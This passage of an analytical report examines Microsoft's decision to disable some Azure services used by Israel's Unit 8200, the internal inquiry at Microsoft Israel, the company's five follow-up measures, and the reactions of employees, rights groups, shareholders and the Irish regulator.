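Microsoft's explanation is that the reporters gave it something specific to look for. It said in August 2025 that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". It is easier to tell from an invoice whether a customer stores a lot of data in the Netherlands than whether it has harmed anyone. However, the Associated Press had already linked Azure to mass surveillance in February 2025, before the first review ended.

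Smith also thanked the Guardian for its sources outside Microsoft, who had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This is partly fair, since intelligence officers knew what was in the archive. But privacy cannot fully explain why the two reviews differed. The second relied entirely on Microsoft's own business records, and Microsoft was just as free to read the ones that existed in May. Some of the Guardian's best evidence also came from inside Microsoft.

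*Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that executives were concerned staff might have concealed information when questioned for the first review. According to Arab News, summarising the Guardian, the May finding rested on assurances from Israel-based staff, and executives in the United States had begun to doubt them. The executives wondered whether some employees had felt more loyal to their country than to the company. The Guardian had identified several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 and whose own online posts said they had served in it or were reservists.

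By June 2026 some outsiders were treating this as settled. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, concluded in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that "those who knew most told the least". That may be right, but the public evidence consists of executives' suspicions, reported through anonymous sources. Some employees may also have believed that they were not allowed to answer. Staff on secret projects often hold security clearances from the customer's government, and the measures Microsoft later announced included clearer guidance on how to handle them. Keeping quiet because of a clearance is different from lying to protect the army, although the effect on the review would be the same.

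### What Microsoft disabled

The cut-off covered "specified IMOD subscriptions and their services". A subscription is an account through which a customer buys and manages Azure services, and the ministry had hundreds of them. Microsoft disabled some of those used by one unit, including particular cloud storage and AI services. It did not disclose which subscriptions it disabled, how many there were, or how much data was involved. Nearly all news reports identified the unit as Unit 8200, which fits the allegations under review.

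Microsoft's other work for Israel continued. Smith told staff that the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the Middle East. In June 2026 Microsoft listed the same categories of product and service for IMOD as it had in May 2025, so the ministry had not lost any category entirely. Other units could still store data and translate text on Azure if they followed the terms. When the Associated Press asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to its other subscriptions, the company did not answer (SecurityWeek).

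Microsoft has announced an end only to specified services for Unit 8200, not to all business with the unit. Some accounts make the decision sound broader. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, for example, says Microsoft terminated its "usage agreement" with the unit. In June 2026 Microsoft called the measure a "suspension decision", a milder phrase than Smith's "cease and disable".

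### The inquiry at Microsoft Israel

In early May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the general manager of its Israeli subsidiary, would step down at the end of the month after four years in the job. The only reason the company gave in *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) was that he was starting a new career in technology and AI. Microsoft praised him for making Israel one of the fastest-growing countries in its group, and had no successor ready.

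The Israeli business newspaper Globes gave a different explanation on 11 May, reporting that a team from Microsoft had come to Israel several weeks earlier to examine the subsidiary, particularly the sales department that dealt with the Ministry of Defense. The team summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. According to Globes, the inquiry had moved on from Unit 8200 to other units, and Microsoft was worried that their use of servers in Europe exposed it to legal action there. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department had also left.

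Haimovich joined Microsoft in 2019 to lead its public sector business in Israel. The Guardian reported that he attended the 2021 meeting between Nadella and Sariel and later oversaw the relationship with Unit 8200, according to Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (2026). By the same account, Microsoft's investigation found that the military had broken the terms of service and that Israel-based employees had not been transparent with the parent company. Haimovich did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

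Some details of Globes' account are less reliable than others. Globes attributed part of it to a source in the software market, and its figure of about 15,000 current and former employees protesting is far above any other count. It also reported that Microsoft France would temporarily run the Israeli business. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reported that company sources rejected this, although it too attributed Haimovich's departure directly to the inquiry. In August, when Microsoft hired Nati Amsterdam from the chipmaker Nvidia to replace Haimovich, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reported that Haimovich was moving temporarily to run the French branch. This looks like a garbled version of the earlier story and is inconsistent with Microsoft's announcement.

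Halverson noted in the Seattle Times article *Leader of Microsoft Israel to step down amid probe* that neither Haimovich nor Microsoft had linked his departure to the inquiry. Microsoft declined to comment. The workers' campaign accused the company of trying to cover up its actions, and The National (2026) asked whether Haimovich was a scapegoat. The reports and the timing make it likely that the inquiry contributed to his departure, but they do not establish that he hid anything or that nobody at headquarters could have known.

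### The final summary and its five measures

Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the factual findings once Covington finished. On 4 June 2026 it released *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, a document of a few pages in the company's own words. The findings took up one short paragraph and had not changed since September 2025. The document gave no new information about which "elements" of the Guardian's reporting the evidence supported, or which parts Smith had called false.

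The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) noted that Microsoft left out Haimovich, the other departures and the team's visit to Israel. Microsoft also did not say whether employees had misled the first review. People familiar with the investigation told reporters that it had examined whether staff in Tel Aviv felt "conflicting loyalties" between their duties to the company and their support for the army (Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*). Even if there are good legal reasons not to discuss individual employees, Microsoft could have said whether its first review received accurate answers without naming anyone. That information matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the next review.

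Most of the summary is about what Microsoft will do differently. It announced five measures, partly on Covington's advice:

1. A stronger review of national security deals before Microsoft signs them, with more attention to human rights.
2. A review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
3. Periodic reviews of its acceptable use and national security policies, and of how they apply when a project or a political situation changes, with closer attention to conflict zones.
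4. More guidance for employees on what the policies mean in practice and when to refer a question upwards.
5. More ways for employees to raise concerns about how the company develops and deploys technology.

The second measure comes closest to addressing the reported problem in Israel, although Microsoft did not name the country. The third could have made a difference after October 2023, when the military's use of Azure grew rapidly under a 2021 contract. It commits Microsoft to reviewing its policies and how they apply, not to inspecting what customers do, although Ynet described it as a way to ensure that customers comply with the policy. None of the measures changes the rule against opening customer content. Microsoft set almost no deadlines and gave no outside body a role in checking the results, though it plans to describe its progress in its annual human rights report.

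The fifth measure was already partly in place. On 5 November 2025 Smith had told employees about "Trusted Technology Review", a new section of the internal portal where they already reported workplace misconduct and security problems. They can use it to report, anonymously if they wish, practices that they believe violate the company's policies on technology. Microsoft's policy against retaliation applies (GeekWire). A dedicated team follows up the reports and passes them to other departments where necessary. Microsoft told its investors the same day in its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025), a month before the annual shareholders' meeting.

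The channel could help an engineer who notices that a customer is filling its storage with intercepted calls. Previously, the engineer might have had to report this to a manager who had worked on the deal. The channel offers less to someone like Joe Lopez, who objected to working for a military contractor at all, because selling to the military does not violate Microsoft's policies. Employees can report a suspected breach but have no vote on which contracts the company signs, and Microsoft did not promise to tell them what it decides.

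## What caused the cut-off, what it achieved and whether it went far enough

### What changed Microsoft's mind

Both the Guardian and the workers' campaign took credit for the September 2025 cut-off. Davies and Abraham (2025) wrote in *Israel/OPT* that the decision "results directly" from the investigation they had published that August into the phone-call archive. In Progressive International's *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military*, Maximillian Alvarez, a journalist who had reported from Microsoft's headquarters during the August protests, called it "a direct concession" to the workers. He also accepted that Microsoft would not have acted without the investigation, so the two claims differ little.

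The campaign's evidence is mostly about timing. Nisreen Jaradat pointed out that Microsoft made the decision less than a month after the protests at its headquarters and executives' homes. Anna Hattle recalled that the company published the results of its first review the same afternoon that workers sent executives their petition in May. Smith held a press conference hours after the sit-in at his office.

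The May example is weak evidence that the protests influenced Microsoft. The company had interviewed dozens of employees for that review, which would have taken more than an afternoon, so the petition did not prompt it. Microsoft may have announced the results sooner because of the petition, but those results cleared the company. The press conference is better evidence, because it shows that a protest could get Microsoft's president to answer questions in public. But Microsoft had announced the Covington review on 15 August, four days before the encampment and 11 days before the sit-in. Those protests cannot have caused the review, though they may have affected how soon Microsoft acted on its early findings.

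By May 2025 workers had been protesting for about seven months, and Microsoft still said it had found no evidence of harm or of a breach. It disabled the services four months later, after the Guardian's investigation. Protest alone had not been enough, but it may still have made a difference, because press reports alone had not been enough either. The May review had cleared Microsoft despite the Associated Press investigation. The August reports were more specific, but by then executives also knew that some employees would risk their jobs over the issue. That may have made it harder to clear the company a second time, though no executive has said so publicly.

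Employees' concerns reached the people who ordered the reviews. In May 2025 Microsoft said it was responding to concerns from employees and the public about media reports, and in its June 2026 summary it also mentioned shareholders. Smith's message announcing the cut-off thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that employees cared about the issue. Such statements are partly politeness, so they do not show which pressure mattered most.

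The protests could also have worked indirectly, by encouraging someone at Microsoft to talk to reporters. Some of the Guardian's sources came from Microsoft, but nobody has shown that the protests influenced them.

Investors had begun to press the company too. According to *Risky Business* (2025), 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in shares filed a proposal on 1 July 2025, five weeks before the investigation came out, asking for a report on how well Microsoft prevents customers from using its products to violate human rights. They held a tiny fraction of a company then worth over $3 trillion, and they did not ask for a cut-off. They could not force Microsoft to act, but they could make it defend its record at the December annual meeting.

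Microsoft may have worried more about legal exposure in Europe. The archive was reportedly in the Netherlands, where European Union data protection law applies. But the public evidence of this worry dates from after the cut-off. Activists complained to a European regulator in December 2025, and Globes reported in May 2026 that the company was concerned about legal action.

The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, gives probably the best short account in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*. It describes mounting pressure from rights groups, employees and shareholders, and says the press investigation prompted the decision. How much the protests added is unknown. Executives' emails and legal advice from August and September 2025 could settle it, especially if they showed whether anyone had proposed a milder response and,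 if so, why the company rejected it.

### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 seems to have moved the archive before Microsoft disabled anything. Davies and Abraham reported that the data apparently left the Netherlands within days of their August investigation, about a month before Microsoft told the ministry of its decision. So the publicity probably did more than the cut-off to get the recordings off Microsoft's servers.

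Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the reporters. Alvarez wrote that a good portion of the data had already moved there, which is more than the Guardian had reported. In June 2026 Microsoft also mentioned an apparent plan to use a competing cloud, citing "public reporting" rather than its own findings.

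Several rights groups allege that Microsoft helped with the move. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* describes a transfer from Europe to Israel. This could fit the Guardian's account, since Amazon has data centres in Israel. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) describes a legal complaint with a similar allegation, which it attributes to Microsoft employees. Helping a customer move its files is a normal service, but it would be much harder to defend if Microsoft did so while investigating what the customer had used the storage for. The employees' evidence is not public.

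Israeli officials played down the loss. According to Fabian, military officials said the unit had backed up its data in advance, so it lost no information. SecurityWeek quotes an anonymous security official who said there would be "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army.

Officials would have reason to deny that the cut-off did harm even if it had. The denial is believable for the recordings, because the unit had weeks to copy them and other large cloud companies could store them. It is less clear how the unit coped without the AI services, because a backup of the recordings does not replace the software for working with them.

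The unit might also have continued under another of the ministry's Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent this. Later that year, Microsoft's board told shareholders that the company had discussed with the ministry "the steps we are taking to ensure compliance", but did not describe those steps. The board also said, more plainly than Smith had, that some of the ministry's use of storage and AI had "violated our terms of service". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability* reproduces the passage containing both statements.

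Supporters of the cut-off can accept all this and still think it mattered because of its effect on future contracts. According to Davies and Abraham, it was the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war began. Hattle argued that it showed the rest of the industry that a company could do this. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argued that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on them, particularly on foreign ones. That would make mass surveillance more expensive for an agency without enough servers of its own. But an agency could instead look for a company that promises never to cut it off.

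Amazon and Google supply Israel's government with cloud services under a programme called Nimbus. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that the contract forbids the two companies to suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. The Decoder reported that they also agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep government and security data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. Microsoft is not part of Nimbus and sold to the ministry under its usual terms, so it was freer to enforce them. If the archive did go to Amazon, Amazon would find it much harder than Microsoft did to cut off access.

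The Decoder, citing Globes, reported in May 2026 that the defence establishment's computing units had already moved large parts of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. The ministry reportedly wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. By early December neither side had announced a renewal. A smaller contract would cost Microsoft money and give the campaign part of what it wants, but it would do little for Palestinians if the same surveillance continued on another company's servers. The ministry's Azure bills since August 2025 would show how much work had moved off Azure, but only the military or its new supplier could say whether the surveillance had resumed elsewhere.

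### Too little or too much

Rights groups mostly welcomed the decision and asked for more. Amnesty International (2025) wanted Microsoft to investigate all its sales of surveillance, AI and related equipment to Israel, and called on other companies to suspend sales that contribute to Israel's crimes. Amnesty has concluded that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza, so it sees one unit's storage as a small part of the problem. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) called the decision "an important first step" and asked for a comprehensive review of Microsoft's business with the Israeli authorities.

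In October 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the suspension "long overdue". With five other organisations, it asked Microsoft how it would provide a remedy, including reparations, to Palestinians affected by any contribution the company had made to abuses. According to EFF, Microsoft had still not explained by May 2026 exactly which services it had suspended or what safeguards remained. In another joint letter that month, EFF asked the company to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Microsoft published its summary four weeks later but did not name the suspended services.

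A coalition of lawyers and human rights groups went further. In a letter of 2 December 2025 it warned Nadella and Smith that Microsoft could face civil and criminal liability for aiding and abetting atrocities in Gaza. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked Microsoft about the letter and received no response. The coalition sent a second one a year later, on the eve of the 2026 annual meeting. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), a press release dated 7 December, it demands:

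- the full factual findings of the Unit 8200 review;
- an independent investigation of all contracts with the Israeli government that may contribute to serious violations of international law;
- an end to any products, services or business that could contribute to such violations.

A court might reject these accusations, but the letters put Microsoft on formal notice, which would make it harder for executives to say later that they had not known of the risk.

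Microsoft has publicly told its critics that it already has a sound process and is improving it. In 2025, the board told shareholders that the company's human rights checks were "robust". The June 2026 summary included the five measures, but not the full findings that critics had asked for.

Other people worry that Microsoft went too far, or could do so next time. Several intelligence officers had told reporters that the archive prevented deadly attacks. If they were right, closing it could have led to deaths. But if the officials who said the unit lost nothing were also right, the cut-off endangered nobody and did little to protect the Palestinians whose calls were in the archive.

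Berger, a doctoral researcher at Stanford Law School who once clerked at Israel's Supreme Court, was more concerned about who should make such decisions. He thought somebody outside the security establishment had to be able to stop abusive surveillance, and that a company like Microsoft could do so. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and an intelligence unit blamed for missing the 7 October attack has a strong incentive to collect more data.

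But Berger was uneasy about leaving such decisions to a company alone. He thought technology firms that store a security agency's data must be "extraordinarily cautious before cutting off access" and should not end lawful, justified programmes. He also asked whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself and not only to storing the results, should worry about governments using Word or Excel for the same purpose. He suggested that American lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in these decisions, but warned that they might restrict companies too hastily.

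Microsoft met some of these concerns by relying on an existing rule and giving the ministry a chance to show that it had complied. But it published so little of its reasoning that outsiders on either side cannot judge whether the cut-off went too far or not far enough.

The fairest way to judge the cut-off is probably by Microsoft's own rule against mass surveillance. If the evidence was as strong as the board's wording suggests, disabling the services was justified. Stopping at one unit is harder to defend unless Microsoft checked the others. Globes reported that the company had begun checking them in 2026, but the June summary covers only the Guardian's allegations. An independent audit of the remaining subscriptions would resolve much of this disagreement, but it would not satisfy people who oppose all work for the Israeli military or who think a cloud company should not police an army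 at war.

### Shareholders and the Irish regulator

Shareholders voted on the investors' proposal on 5 December 2025, and the board opposed it. It failed, as did all five other outside proposals, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). But it won 26.34 per cent of the vote, with about 1.34 billion votes for and 3.74 billion against, according to Microsoft's published results. That is a lot for a proposal whose sponsors held so few shares. Support from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, may have helped. GeekWire described ISS's support as rare for a first-time proposal. The other leading adviser, Glass Lewis, recommended voting against it.

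JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal and linked it to the movement to boycott Israel. ADL (2025) described the proposal as "targeting Israel" and warned of growing support for such campaigns. The objection has some basis, because the proposal asked about misuse by Microsoft's customers in general but its supporters relied heavily on Gaza in arguing for it. However, a wish to target Israel probably does not explain most of the votes for it, since a separate proposal about data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records received slightly more support, at 27.48 per cent.

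The investors re-filed their shareholder proposal in 2026. The 56 filers held more than $300 million in shares, almost four times the 2025 total, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The same group's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026) calls the cut-off "commendable", but objects that it dealt with only one case and that journalists, not Microsoft, had discovered the misuse. The filers also argued that firing protesters may deter other employees from reporting abuses, which is a serious concern because Microsoft relies partly on its staff to notice misuse.

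The new proposal also cites US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of Microsoft's cloud. The text published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group, overstates what Microsoft acknowledged, saying that the company confirmed in June that its cloud held mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Microsoft had confirmed only "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, and it described the storage of phone calls as the newspaper's allegation.

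This time both advisory firms recommended voting against two Israel-related proposals, according to a notice from the Anti-Defamation League and JLens carried by Targeted News Service. Without ISS's support, the investors were less likely to match their 2025 result. Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* gives the date of the vote as 8 December 2026.

The legal complaint went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads enforcement of EU data protection law against Microsoft because the company has its European headquarters there. Press reports name the Irish Council for Civil Liberties as a complainant, along with Ekō, an advocacy group that had backed the 2025 shareholder proposal. The two groups want the commission to investigate Microsoft's processing of Israeli military and government data and to stop any that is unlawful. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025)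 reported that the council had sent the commission internal Microsoft files, and that Microsoft disputed the council's claims about how effective the company's own inquiries were.

On 4 December 2025 the commission said the complaint was "currently under assessment", according to AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). Investors were still citing the complaint as a risk to Microsoft in 2026. If the commission opens a full inquiry, it can order the company to hand over records, including any that show who moved the archive and when.
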